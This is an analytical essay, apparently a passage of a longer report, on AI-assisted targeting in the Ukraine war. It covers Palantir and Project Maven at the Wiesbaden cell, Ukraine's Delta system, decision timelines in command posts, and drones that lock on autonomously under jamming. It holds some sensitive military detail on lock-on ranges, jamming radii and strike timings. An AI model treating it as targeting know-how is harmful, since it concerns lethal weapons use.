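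Bergengruen repeated the sentence a year later and attributed it to Karp. Her reporting makes it credible that the armed forces used the software. She watched three men in cargo pants, apparently soldiers, go to meet Palantir staff in a room booked under a false name. But she travelled into Ukraine with a Palantir employee and saw the battlefield software only in an office demonstration, which can't establish what share of strikes depended on it. Meduza cites an early Washington Post report that Ukrainian forces and NATO analysts used the software to track Russian troops and predict their actions. That report is also evidence that the software was used, but it doesn't give the share of strikes that relied on it.

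Other writers have since built on Karp's claim. An article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir allegedly enables Israel's AI targeting amid Israel's war in Gaza* treats it as a clue to what Palantir's software does for Israel. Karp is still the claim's only source, and he was selling the product. At another event, covered in AI Business' *Palantir CEO*, he said that an army without digital targeting was at "a massive disadvantage" against one that had it.

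Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had already taken the opposite view, telling a defence conference in November 2022 that the "tech bros" weren't helping much in Ukraine and would try to take credit anyway. His job was to supply conventional weapons, so he had an interest in the argument too.

Karp has since claimed a smaller role for Palantir. In the UNITED24 Media interview of May 2026, he said of Ukraine's targeting system that "parts of that system are us", but that Ukrainians had built a large part of it. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Showing the World*, he said Palantir supplies the underlying software on which Ukrainians build their own tools. He went further with a German audience, saying that Ukrainians write and control almost all of the code for air defence and targeting, and that Palantir has no access to it. The newsletter Events in Ukraine, which quotes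 these remarks, points out that he wanted German customers.

Each version suited its audience, since investors like to hear that a company is indispensable, a Ukrainian outlet likes to hear that Ukrainians did the work, and a German ministry wants to hear that an American supplier can't read its data. The statements could all be partly true if Palantir supplied a foundation and Ukrainian engineers built most of the targeting tools on it. But a company that supplies a database and can't see how its customer uses it isn't "responsible" for the targeting in any ordinary sense, and would have trouble knowing how much targeting the customer did.

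If Karp meant all Ukrainian strikes, his claim was probably an exaggeration when he made it and is even less likely to be true now. Drones still caused few casualties in 2022, so "most of the targeting" in February 2023 would have had to include a large share of ordinary artillery fire, and many gun crews were using Ukrainian programs such as Kropyva. By 2025 drones caused most casualties, and their crews mostly found targets with their own cameras and shared them through Delta. The claim is much more plausible if he meant only long-range rockets in 2022 and 2023, because the Americans who helped find targets for those rockets were using software that Palantir had built.

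### Deep strikes, air attacks and the short-range drone war

Fedorov's list of joint work doesn't mention the short-range drone war. Events in Ukraine argues that Palantir serves the higher levels of planning while Delta serves the tactical level. This is one commentator's inference, but it fits the minister's list.

The work on that list needs a different kind of checking from an FPV crew's work. An arms factory in Russia doesn't move, so planners can spend days comparing images of it and asking what it makes and who works there at night. Their most likely errors are relying on old information and guessing wrongly about what happens inside. Software that helps them plan a drone's route past air defences doesn't affect either error. Fedorov wrote that Ukraine uses Palantir's technology in planning deep strikes, but did not say whether that includes choosing targets.

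Analysing air attacks is even further removed from nominating targets. It can show which routes Russian drones take and which defences they get past. The results help commanders decide where to place guns and interceptors, and a mistake would probably leave a city exposed or waste an interceptor.

An FPV drone crew has minutes at most, and often seconds, to check a target. Palantir's documented work is mainly in areas where people have the most time to check, while most hurried approvals happen in a part of the war that Ukrainian software serves. Palantir therefore probably did not supply the software behind any given hasty drone strike on a tree line.

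Tsvok, the defence ministry's AI chief, told Hunder that the goal is a single operating system that recommends decisions to everyone from front-line units to strategic command. He said Ukraine keeps a human in the loop, but AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. He framed the problem as how people can keep up with the systems' proposals, but the proposals could also wait until people are ready to review them.

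### The targeting cell in Wiesbaden

The best evidence on outside help with targets concerns a headquarters that the United States and its allies ran for Ukraine in Wiesbaden, Germany. The account of joint target selection there comes from a long New York Times investigation by Adam Entous, published in March 2025. Ten days later Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until February 2024, confirmed that the headquarters existed and called it a "secret weapon". According to Kyiv Independent's *Zaluzhnyi reveals details of Wiesbaden HQ in Ukraine's war effort*, he said it began in Stuttgart in April 2022 and described its work as planning operations, running war games and determining which weapons Ukraine needed.

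Evans's Spectator article, *America’s involvement in Ukraine is finally being revealed*, summarises the investigation and describes how the partnership began. Two Ukrainian generals travelled to Poland in a convoy of unmarked cars, then flew on to meet Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. About 20 Ukrainian intelligence officers, planners and communicators then moved to Wiesbaden. Every morning, they and the Americans reviewed Russian weapons and units, using evidence that included satellite images and intercepted communications, and chose the most valuable targets.

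#### What Maven did

The Americans searched for those targets with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that started in 2017 by using AI to pick out objects in drone video. Palantir later built the programme's main platform, Maven Smart System, which puts detections, images and other intelligence on one map. Katrina Manson, a journalist who spent years reporting on the programme for a book, said in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the AI performed badly in Ukraine at first because nobody had adapted it to snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and pressed suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long Russian column that was trying to reach Kyiv.

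Overnight retraining was a reasonable response to an emergency, but it left little time for testing. A model trained on images of tanks in a column on a road may also do worse at detecting a single tank under trees. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in an early deployment in Somalia. The software had improved by 2022, but its error rate in Ukraine is not public.

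By May 2022 the corps was sending Ukraine what it called "points of interest", which often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. It sent 70 on some days, or about one every 20 minutes over 24 hours, and 267 on its record day, or about one every five minutes. Several analysts could work at once, so these intervals don't measure how long anyone spent on a single point, but whoever was checking must have been under more pressure on the record day.

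These numbers also help to test Karp's claim. In 2024 Ukrainian personnel were adding about 20,000 enemy objects a day to Delta, and even the record of 267 is little more than 1% of that. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and many objects on the map never become targets. The American points were also more valuable than the average entry. David's *Command & Deploy*, another review of Manson's book, lists ammunition depots, fuel stores and command posts among the targets Ukraine struck with HIMARS, a truck-mounted American launcher for guided rockets.

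*Pentagon wants to revive top secret commando program in Ukraine* (Responsible Statecraft, 2023) summarises a February 2023 Washington Post report, which found that the United States supplied coordinates for the "vast majority" of strikes with HIMARS and other advanced weapons. The article's standfirst changed this to "every single strike against Russia", which would include every mortar round. Karp may have generalised in a similar way a week earlier, from the strikes that his company's software supported to most strikes of any kind.

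#### Who decided to fire

Ukraine gave the order to fire. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said in May 2022 that the United States did not "participate in the targeting decisions of the Ukrainian military", the Kyiv Independent reported. A European official later told the Times that the Americans were "part of the kill chain now". Both statements can be true if Kirby meant only the order to fire. Finding a headquarters, ranking it above other targets and sending its location is most of the work of nominating a target.

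Manson explained that the Americans chose the term "points of interest" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. The term left responsibility with Ukraine, but it gave Ukrainian officers no more information about the places identified. Each army might have relied on the other to do the real checking, the Americans because Ukraine would decide and the Ukrainians because the Americans had already looked.

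Whether that happened depends on what the Ukrainians did when they received a point. If they flew a drone over it to determine the exact position, they also had another chance to see what was there. But Manson said the Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds of an American detection, which is too little time to send a drone. In those cases the Ukrainian approval was nominal unless the officer already knew the target from earlier sightings or had live video of it.

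According to Evans, the Americans told Ukraine to use its own intelligence for targets inside Russia, although the Kyiv Independent's summary of the same investigation reports that they supplied coordinates for such targets. The accounts probably describe different stages, since Washington loosened its limits over time. Ukrainian commanders also sometimes ignored American advice. These refusals concerned policy and strategy. Neither Evans nor Kraus gives an example of an officer rejecting a point because the software or an analyst had misidentified it.

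### Wiesbaden and the command post compared

The arrangements in Wiesbaden put more people between a sighting and a strike than most front-line command posts do.

| | Wiesbaden cell | Front-line command post |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a target | American analysts using Maven | A drone crew, lookout or duty officer |
| Main evidence | Satellite images and intercepts | Live drone video |
| Who reviews it | American analysts, then Ukrainian officers | Often one duty officer, sometimes only the pilot |
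| Who orders the strike | Ukrainian command | A duty officer, commander or authorised pilot |
| Last chance to stop | Before the rocket launches | While the pilot still has a working link |

Having more people check a target helps only if they bring different information. Ten officers looking at the same satellite image can all mistake a barn for a depot, while one duty officer with live video may see a child walk out of it. The cell had intercepts and other material that a command post rarely has, and hours to compare it, but at a command post somebody can often watch the target until the drone hits.

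The cell's time advantage also depended on the target. In the summer of 2022 it concentrated on depots and headquarters, which stay in place long enough to be checked repeatedly. After Ukraine struck the headquarters of Russia's 58th Army in the Kherson region, the staff moved, the Americans tracked them, and the Ukrainians hit them again. A year later, David reports, improved versions of Maven were helping to find mobile missile launchers and radars. These can leave within minutes, so as the software improved, reviewers had to check harder cases in less time.

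A large headquarters does not guarantee careful review. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Manson described an American decision process with people at six points. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at one of the three a person had become a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Nothing ties that officer to Ukraine, but the remark is a reason not to assume that rank and good equipment produce scrutiny.

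People told Manson that Maven could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data. An investigator could, in principle, trace a bad strike back to the image and the analyst behind it. Outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon has exempted the programme from freedom-of-information requests.

Most of what outsiders know about Maven's use for Ukraine comes from Manson's interviews. A Ukrainian officer told her that Maven's impact in 2023 "was huge". Kraus praises her neutrality but wonders whether her sources sometimes gave her a curated view. Many of them had built or championed the system. Palantir also had a good deal at stake. According to Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, the company was on its way out of the Pentagon when it won its first Maven contract. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, had always argued that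 the only way to improve such software was to use it in real wars before it was reliable.

### Suppliers behind the suppliers

Maven uses technology from several companies besides Palantir, including Amazon, Microsoft and the contractors ECS Federal and L3Harris, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Of these, Amazon and Microsoft have the clearest connection to target selection for Ukraine, because Manson names both among the companies that the Americans asked for better algorithms in 2022. If one of those algorithms mistook a grain lorry for a missile launcher, the Ukrainian officer who received the point of interest would probably not have known which company had trained the algorithm.

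Other well-known suppliers have a weaker connection to targeting. Capella's radar satellites could help find vehicles, and the Pentagon wanted their images as the invasion approached, but CIRSD's account doesn't link them to any particular strike. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has helped Ukrainian officials identify more than 230,000 Russians, according to Bergengruen. The officials she interviewed used it to connect soldiers with alleged war crimes, which means identifying people after the event rather than choosing whom to strike.

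All these companies benefit from being associated with the war. An investor told Bergengruen that buyers at a European defence conference wouldn't look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. Ukraine's government benefits too, because it markets the country as a laboratory for military technology. Kyiv is therefore unlikely to correct a supplier that exaggerates its part in Ukrainian targeting. Suppliers also have a strong incentive not to disclose any case in which their software picked out the wrong building.

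## Who confirms targets in Ukrainian command posts, and how fast

Several reporters and researchers have sat in Ukrainian command posts and watched soldiers pick targets and order strikes. They could see who spoke up, who gave the order and roughly how long it took, details that official descriptions of the software leave out. In most of their accounts, a few people watch screens and one of them, often of modest rank, decides whether to strike. The decision can take seconds, while the weapon usually takes minutes to arrive.

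### A soldier on a tree line

The fullest account of a single attack comes from Méheut and Konovalova, who visited the First Separate Assault Regiment in the summer of 2026. In its underground command post, duty officers typed into laptops behind dozens of screens, and one of them coordinated units on the ground. The live drone video showed green, blue and orange frames, and a red one flashed to mark a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line.

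A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates on the shared map, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in on him. The first one missed, and the officer passed the target to drone teams from two other units. The article doesn't report what happened to the soldier or the other two drones.

At least six people probably saw the targeted man on a screen before the first attack drone arrived: the reconnaissance drone's pilot; the duty officer, who logged his position; the commander, whose call sign is Pyrotechnician; and the pilots of the three attack drones, assuming the usual one pilot per drone. The handover added at least one person in each of the two other units, for a total of at least eight. These numbers are estimates based on the equipment, because the article describes only what the duty officer did.

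The duty officer could have prevented the most by not entering the soldier on the map, because the other units would then probably not have known he was there. The commander could have called off the whole attack. Each attack pilot could have turned away while the video link held, but two more drones would still have been coming. The reconnaissance pilot had no weapon but could have warned the others if the soldier had looked Ukrainian. The crews in the other two units could have refused the job, but they would have had to doubt a target they had just watched another unit attack.

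Most of the viewers probably relied on the same reconnaissance video, so these weren't eight independent checks. It is also unclear how anyone knew he was Russian. The software may have classified him, somebody may have recognised his equipment, or the regiment may have known it had nobody on that tree line. The last would have been the best evidence, because it doesn't depend on the video.

ZN.UA, a Ukrainian news site that retold the story the same day, wrote that the operator logs the coordinates after confirming the target. That may well be the rule, but Méheut and Konovalova describe no separate confirmation between the red frame and the officer logging the position. They also don't describe what happens after an orange frame, which marks cases where friend and foe are hard to tell apart, so it remains unknown what officers do about those.

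### Who gives the order

Watling and Reynolds (2025) describe a more formal arrangement in *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024*. The two researchers, from the British defence think tank RUSI, visited Ukrainian brigades in November 2024 and January 2025. Reconnaissance drones generally stream video to battalion and brigade command posts, where an intelligence officer, a fires officer (who directs artillery and other strikes) and a representative of the commander assess the footage and authorise action. Ukrainian combat units generally lack fire controllers, the soldiers who direct strikes from the front line in many other armies, so the people who decide usually see the target only on video.

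Having three people in the room helps because they have different jobs. The intelligence officer identifies the object and can say "that's a tractor" without giving up a strike of their own. This is harder to say when one person has to identify the target, find a weapon for it and answer for the results.

Other accounts show less separation. The chief of staff known as Vito, who claimed the tank for the Nemesis drone regiment, was not yet an officer when he ran the command post, according to Ukrainska Pravda. He had a humanities background and no combat experience before he was called up in spring 2024. Vito ordered the attack almost at once, and a soldier on the planning team passed on the order. The regiment works closely with the brigades in its sector but isn't subordinate to them, and Ukrainska Pravda mentions no brigade officer approving the strike.

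Heorhii Volkov, who leads a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, orders the strike himself in the attack that CEPA describes. His teams receive some objectives from headquarters and propose others. At least two levels of command have considered an objective that headquarters sends, but when his own crew proposes a target and he approves it, a single unit finds, confirms and attacks it. CEPA's account begins with a Russian soldier leaving a tree line and ends with a drone diving on a vehicle, but it doesn't explain how the crew got from the soldier to the vehicle, which shows how hard it is to reconstruct a decision from a news story.

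An app called Hryfon Zakhid may leave the work to even fewer people. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*, reports that it lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet, in real time and without radio. Someone else may approve the targets before the operator assigns them, but if the operator does both, the crew's pilot is the only other person left to object.

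A duty officer, a unit commander or a pilot may confirm the target, depending on the unit and the weapon. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, a study of what the war means for NATO and EU armies, concludes that drones have shifted authority to lower tactical levels. Watling found that control once held by a brigade headquarters now has to be held one level lower.

Checks by lower-ranking soldiers aren't necessarily worse. The Nemesis soldiers had been watching their sector for months and would probably notice an unfamiliar vehicle sooner than a colonel at a distant headquarters. But in a small team, the person with authority to refuse a strike may also be the keenest to attack, as Vito was.

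### How weapon and range change the check

An FPV drone pilot can still check the target late in the flight. *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, published by T4P, a Ukrainian initiative that documents war crimes, points out that an operator can potentially watch a person almost until impact and adjust the drone's path. T4P argues that this gives the pilot a better chance of recognising a civilian than someone launching a missile has. However, the pilot's narrow, shaking picture and draining battery limit the opportunity to check.

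A howitzer crew has no such opportunity, since nobody can call back a shell, so the approval before firing has to be right. Watling found that, for their own safety, gun crews also keep the guns dug in behind mesh screens and look for Russian drones overhead before they fire. An observer can therefore learn very little from a pause before firing about whether anyone is checking the target.

A fires officer gave Watling and Reynolds two examples in which artillery, usually thought slower than drones, was faster. He needed hours to plan an attack with FPV drones and immobilise one tank. On another occasion, a reconnaissance drone found a platoon of tanks on the move, and he fired five BONUS shells, which knocked out three tanks within two minutes. These shells release smaller munitions that search the ground below them for vehicles. Once he had fired, he could not have stopped them from hitting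 a civilian lorry if one had driven in among the tanks.

The arrangement changes again at longer range. For *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, Farrell (2026) spent time with the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment, which attacks targets roughly 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front. A launch crew assembles the drones, launches them from a catapult and takes shelter. Pilots who may be anywhere in Ukraine then fly them by satellite internet. The launch crew can't check the target's identification because it isn't flying the drone when the target is found.

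Two of the regiment's other drone types, the Ram-2X and the Bulava, fly with a separate reconnaissance drone that spots targets and relays the signal, which gives someone a second view. Farrell mentions no such companion for the American-built Hornet, which costs about $5,000 and has its own Starlink terminal. The regiment reports directly to an army corps, which suggests that senior officers set its priorities, but Farrell doesn't describe who approves a strike on an individual lorry.

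For weapons that fly hundreds of miles, planning and launch preparation alone can take from 30 minutes to several hours, according to Yurii Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for innovation. Interviewed for *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (Epstein, 2025), he described the process as more complex and meticulously planned. Planners have time to compare evidence, although they may be relying on a picture taken hours earlier.

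### Civilians and friendly troops

Longer range gives reviewers more time, but it can also make targets harder to identify as military. A lorry five kilometres from the front is probably carrying military supplies, while one on a highway in occupied Crimea may be carrying civilian goods. Mid-range drones now patrol such highways and occupied cities, looking for fuel transporters and supply trucks. A good second view might confirm that a lorry is military if it has military markings, but an unmarked fuel tanker looks much the same whether it is going to a tank battalion or a petrol station.

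None of these accounts describes a rule that a more senior officer must approve strikes near civilians. Such a rule may exist in orders that the army keeps secret, and individual units may have their own. The Nemesis regiment's attack on a mansion in an occupied town is the closest to a test case. The soldiers had strong evidence that Russian forces were using the building, because they had watched it by day and seen many Russian troops, military traffic and checkpoints at the entrance. Ukrainska Pravda mentions no discussion of who lived nearby.

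During the same operation, the drone dropped two smaller bombs on soldiers who had gathered near vehicles after an earlier strike. The crew had studied the mansion for a long time, but these people had only just arrived. They were probably soldiers because they were at a known Russian command post, so their identification depended mostly on evidence about the building.

Near the front, the greater danger may be to Ukrainian troops. Watling and Reynolds report that each battalion has to keep four to six reconnaissance drones flying for its headquarters, and that four of them watch the battalion's own fight, which should give officers a good idea of where their soldiers are. Yet the Nemesis staff, who had live video from several units and a shared map, were surprised when somebody else's FPV drone hit the tank they were chasing. They guessed, "Must be some of our infantry nearby."

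Location has become less useful for identifying targets because Russian soldiers now move forward in groups of two to five, hide from thermal cameras under special sheeting, and settle close to Ukrainian positions. Vehicles that are easy to identify have become rare. Watling counted 23 Russian tanks detected within 70 kilometres of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. Volkov told CEPA that motorcycles and quad bikes are now the norm. Officers therefore spend less time recognising tanks and more time judging small figures on foot or on vehicles that a civilian might also ride.

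### What the published times measure

Ukrainian officials and officers have given several figures for how fast they can strike. The best-known comes from Myronenko, who told Epstein that Delta had cut the time needed to detect a target and relay the data for a strike from as much as 72 hours to around two minutes. The 8th Corps said its trial of Target Hub, Delta's module for assigning targets, cut a wait of up to three days to minutes. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that his artillery once needed at least 20 minutes and now needs three to five.

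The table sets these figures beside the times that appear elsewhere in the same accounts.

| Who or what | Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers, Delta's recognition software | 2.2 seconds on average | Object comes into view, presumably | Software detects it |
| Myronenko, before Delta | Up to 72 hours | Detection | Data relayed for a strike |
| Myronenko, with Delta | About 2 minutes | Detection | Data relayed for a strike |
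| 8th Corps, before Target Hub | Up to 3 days | Target report | Decision from above |
| 8th Corps, with Target Hub | "Minutes" | Sighting | Strike |
| Khartiia battalion, earlier | At least 20 minutes | Unit reports a position | First artillery rounds |
| Khartiia battalion, now | 3 to 5 minutes | Unit reports a position | First artillery rounds |
| Myronenko, FPV drone | As little as 3 minutes | Launch | Arrival at target |
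| Myronenko, 155 mm howitzer | A few minutes | Fire command | Firing |
| Myronenko, long-range weapons | 30 minutes to several hours | Start of planning | Launch |
| First Separate Assault Regiment | "Minutes" | Coordinates logged | Three drones closing in |
| Nemesis regiment, tank | 7 or 8 minutes, then about 10 | Order to attack | Expected arrival |
| Fires officer, BONUS shells | Within 2 minutes | First shell, apparently | Three tanks knocked out |
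| Fires officer, FPV drones | Hours | Start of planning | One tank immobilised |

Almost no two of these figures cover the same interval, so they can't be ranked or averaged, but some can be added together. Myronenko's two minutes end when the data is sent to a unit, and his fastest FPV drone then takes three more minutes to reach the target. A drone that starts on the ground therefore needs at least five minutes from detection to impact, even with no time spent arming it or considering the target. Spotting, targeting and striking within two minutes, as in the headline on Epstein's article, is possible only with a gun that is ready to fire or a drone that is already in the air.

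The 72-hour starting point is doubtful. Epstein's article calls it both an average and a maximum, and it can't be both. The 8th Corps' figure is also three days, and the corps ran its trial with the defence ministry, where Myronenko works, so the two figures may share an origin. A fall from 72 hours to two minutes would make the process 2,160 times faster, so the comparison seems to be between the worst old case and a good new one.

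Khartiia's figures are more believable. They come from an officer describing his own battalion, cover the same interval before and after, and imply a process four to seven times faster. But that interval ends with the first artillery rounds, and other outlets soon reported the figures differently. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented them as the time needed to plan and carry out a drone strike. ZN.UA's version put the gap between detection and strike at seconds. Méheut and Konovalova encouraged this by writing that Ukrainian drones can spot and hit anything that moves "within seconds", although the attack they described took minutes.

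None of these figures shows how long anyone looked at the target. The account of the Nemesis tank comes closest, because the reporters were in the room. Vito decided within moments, the crew spent seven or eight minutes changing the drone's load, and the flight was due to take about ten. Studying the video for a full minute before giving the order would have added about 6% to the time before the drone arrived. He could also have ordered the crew to start rearming and studied the video while they worked, without delaying the drone.

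The same extra minute would add 20 to 33% to Khartiia's artillery time and 50% to Myronenko's two minutes. Officers are therefore under the most pressure to approve quickly when the weapon is ready. An officer waiting for a drone to be loaded has time to reconsider, as long as the video is still running and someone is willing to cancel the flight.

### Where the saved minutes came from

Most of the time Khartiia saved probably came from faster communication. The interval begins when a unit reports an enemy position, so somebody has already looked at the target and decided that it is Russian. The remaining steps are passing on the report, deciding whether to fire, and aiming and loading the gun. Pyrotechnician, the assault regiment's commander, recalled long radio exchanges that he no longer needs because the map shows who is where. Software could cut a quarter of an hour from these steps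 without reducing the time anybody spends looking at the target.

The new figure of three to five minutes still allows little time for a second opinion. If the gun crew takes two of those minutes, one to three remain for receiving the report and deciding. That is enough time to open the attached video, but probably not to send another drone for a closer look unless one is already nearby.

Units in the 8th Corps no longer wait for superiors who could refuse a target, so the change removed a decision as well as some paperwork. In a statement quoted by Euromaidan Press, the corps joked that the Russians used to have three days "while we coordinate the papers" and now have only "a few minutes to pray". The corps did not publish the number of strikes in the trial, the average time or the number of mistakes.

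The trial probably also changed which targets the corps could attack. After a three-day delay, the targets still worth hitting must have been bunkers, depots and other things that stayed put. Without the delay, the corps can also strike lorries and groups of soldiers, but an officer has less time to watch each of them beforehand. The old process didn't check these moving targets better, because they mostly escaped before it finished.

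With Delta, analysts can also keep checking a target after someone has ordered the strike. In the American sequence that James Andreasen describes for the Modern War Institute, an intelligence section validates a report, a headquarters prioritizes it, and only then does another cell assign a weapon. On Delta's shared map, an analyst can refine the identification while a strike crew works out whether it has the range and the right load. This saves time without removing the analyst, but the crew might attack a vehicle before the analyst recognizes it as an ambulance.

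Andreasen recommends that American exercises measure the time from detection to a correct engagement decision. This would be much better than any measure in the table, because a unit couldn't improve it by approving everything. To calculate it, someone would have to determine afterwards which decisions were correct.

There is little sign that units use the time saved to examine targets for longer. Tsvok, the defence ministry's AI chief, told Méheut and Konovalova that the side able to decide faster will have the advantage. Officers use Delta to avoid bad strikes, but the examples they give are of wasted ones. The record attached to each target is meant to keep the next unit from attacking a howitzer that is already disabled or repeating tactics that failed. It could also help a unit notice that a target had been misidentified as a howitzer, but nobody in these reports describes this happening.

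### The exercise in Estonia

In a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian crews used the same methods against allied forces. Ukrainian drone units "decimated" alliance formations in simulated attacks, Méheut and Konovalova report. *Winning*, from the military news site StrategyPage, reports that two battalions were hit repeatedly and rendered ineffective. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Crow recalled vehicles appearing nonstop on Delta's screen, each of which could be destroyed with a click. "It was like a carnival for us," he said. He credited AI with helping to spot the vehicles so quickly.

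Andreasen describes a similar result in Germany, where a platoon-sized group of Ukrainian drone specialists stopped an American armoured brigade. The Americans often saw parts of the fight, but the information was too slow to reach the people who could act on it. Ukrainian reconnaissance crews passed targets to strike crews, who could act on them immediately and already had their commanders' authority to do so.

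Both exercises are good evidence that a force with shared video, a common map and delegated authority can beat one without them, but they are poor evidence about how well such a force checks its targets. A simulated strike on the wrong vehicle hurts nobody, so Crow had little reason to pause and check. The formations he faced were also easier to see than most on the Ukrainian front, where Russian soldiers have learned to hide and armoured columns are rare.

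An exercise could still measure how often crews mark the wrong targets, which combat reporting can't. The organisers know where every participating vehicle is, and could compare those positions with the objects the Ukrainian crews marked and attacked to count how many marked vehicles belonged to farmers or delivery firms and how many to the crews' own side. The published accounts of the exercises in Estonia and Germany give the number of defeated units but not the number of wrong targets.

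### What visitors could not see

The army controls access to command posts, and the units that reporters visit are probably better than average. Farrell calls the 422nd Regiment elite. Watling chose to study units that had done unusually well, and withheld their names for security reasons. Other soldiers appear only under call signs. A tired brigade with too few drones and a duty officer on a second shift may check targets less carefully, or may work so slowly that it has more time to check them.

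Visitors did see failures. Besides the missed soldier and the escaped tank, the Nemesis crew's largest bomb stuck when they tried to drop it on the mansion, then came loose and hit the wrong part of the roof. Because the visitors' reports include such failures, they are more trustworthy than the videos units publish themselves, which favour hits. But none of these failures happened because someone doubted the target.

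These reporters describe four attacks in any detail (the running soldier, the tank, the mansion and Volkov's vehicle), and in none of them did an officer refuse the target. If officers rejected one proposed target in ten because they doubted the identification, the chance of seeing no rejection in four cases would be about 66%. If they rejected half of all targets, it would be about 6%. The reports therefore suggest that refusals are not very frequent, but four cases are too few to tell whether a unit refuses one target in ten or never refuses.

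Even those percentages would be valid only if the four attacks were a random sample, which they aren't. Reporters write about strikes because drones take off and something explodes. When a duty officer looks at a green frame, recognises a tractor and moves on to the next screen, nothing is launched, and a visitor in the room may not notice that the officer has rejected a target. No unit in these accounts has published a count of such rejections.

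## Drones that finish the attack without their operator

In the command posts that reporters visited, an officer could call off a drone attack while somebody still controlled the drone. Lock-on shortens the time available to do this, because a pilot who has handed control to the drone's computer may lose the radio link seconds later. In most Ukrainian systems with lock-on, a person chooses the target, but developers and officials describe a few systems, Ukrainian and Russian, in which no person does.

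### Why jamming moved the software onto the drone

An ordinary FPV drone uses radio to send video to its pilot and receive steering commands. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on those frequencies, so the pilot loses the video and control of the drone, often just before impact.

Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, which draws on dozens of interviews with drone manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or gun within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger stations disrupt drones over much wider areas. Friendly jamming also disrupts drones, a problem that Delta's Mission Control module was designed to reduce.

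Software on the drone also helps when a hill or building blocks the signal as the drone descends, or when the video arrives two or three seconds late. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 56 to 83 metres in that time. The software also helps with hitting a moving vehicle from the side, which takes skill that many new pilots lack. Soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day.

Russian crews face jamming too, especially over Ukrainian cities. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes both armies using drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own.

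### From the pilot's choice to the impact

CSIS gives a detailed sequence for VGI-9, which manufacturers described as one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems.

1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN code to unlock the targeting function. A Russian soldier who recovers the drone can't use the function without it.
2. The pilot flies to the area by hand, watching live video with an enlarged picture in one corner. The screen also shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the link fails on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.
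3. The pilot searches for a target and confirms it by eye.
4. The pilot activates lock-on, and the drone's computer steers towards the selected point.
5. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank. If it fails, the drone carries on.
6. The drone strikes. It can hit a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h, though not reliably at an exact spot.

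The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a simpler-looking version of the same thing. Its module, a camera and a small computer board, costs about $50 to $100 and fits where an FPV drone's front camera usually goes. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in a zoomed view and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. None of these programs has to establish that the truck is military, so they will follow a civilian van just as well if the pilot selects one.

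ZIR, a kit about the size of a bar of soap, also detects objects by itself and can lock on from 1 km away. Its software recognises infantry, tanks, artillery and trucks, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Recognising civilian cars could make the drone safer if the crew uses the category to exclude them. But Russian soldiers also drive civilian cars, and CSIS lists them among the system's target types, so the drone could attack a family's car, depending on how somebody sets up the mission.

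With VGI-9, the pilot looks for the object before the software follows it, and may misread a blurred shape. ZIR's software may find and label the object first. The pilot then has to decide whether the label is right, and may accept one they would never have come up with themselves.

### Thirty-six seconds

CSIS reports that the range of onboard recognition has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from 1 km away would take 36 seconds to reach its target.

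The table shows how long the drone takes to reach a stationary target from each distance, and how much of that time passes before it enters a 300-metre jamming bubble around the target.

| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | Time before the jamming starts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 seconds | None |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 61 seconds |

The first row helps explain why developers worked on range. A system that locks on at 300 metres does so at the edge of the jammed area, where the pilot may already be losing the video feed. At 1 km, the pilot can select the target calmly and let the drone fly into the jamming.

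The pilot can withdraw the approval only while the link works. If a portable jammer is the only obstacle, a pilot who locks on at 1 km has about 25 seconds to change their mind before losing the link for the last 11 seconds of the flight. If a larger jammer or a hill cuts the link at lock-on, nobody can withdraw the approval during the whole 36 seconds. A video delay of two or three seconds leaves the pilot slightly less time to decide.

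A person walking at 5 km/h covers 50 metres in 36 seconds. If a pilot locks on to a parked Russian truck and the link fails immediately, a villager 40 metres away can reach the truck before the drone does. The duty officer may see this on a reconnaissance drone's video but be unable to prevent it.

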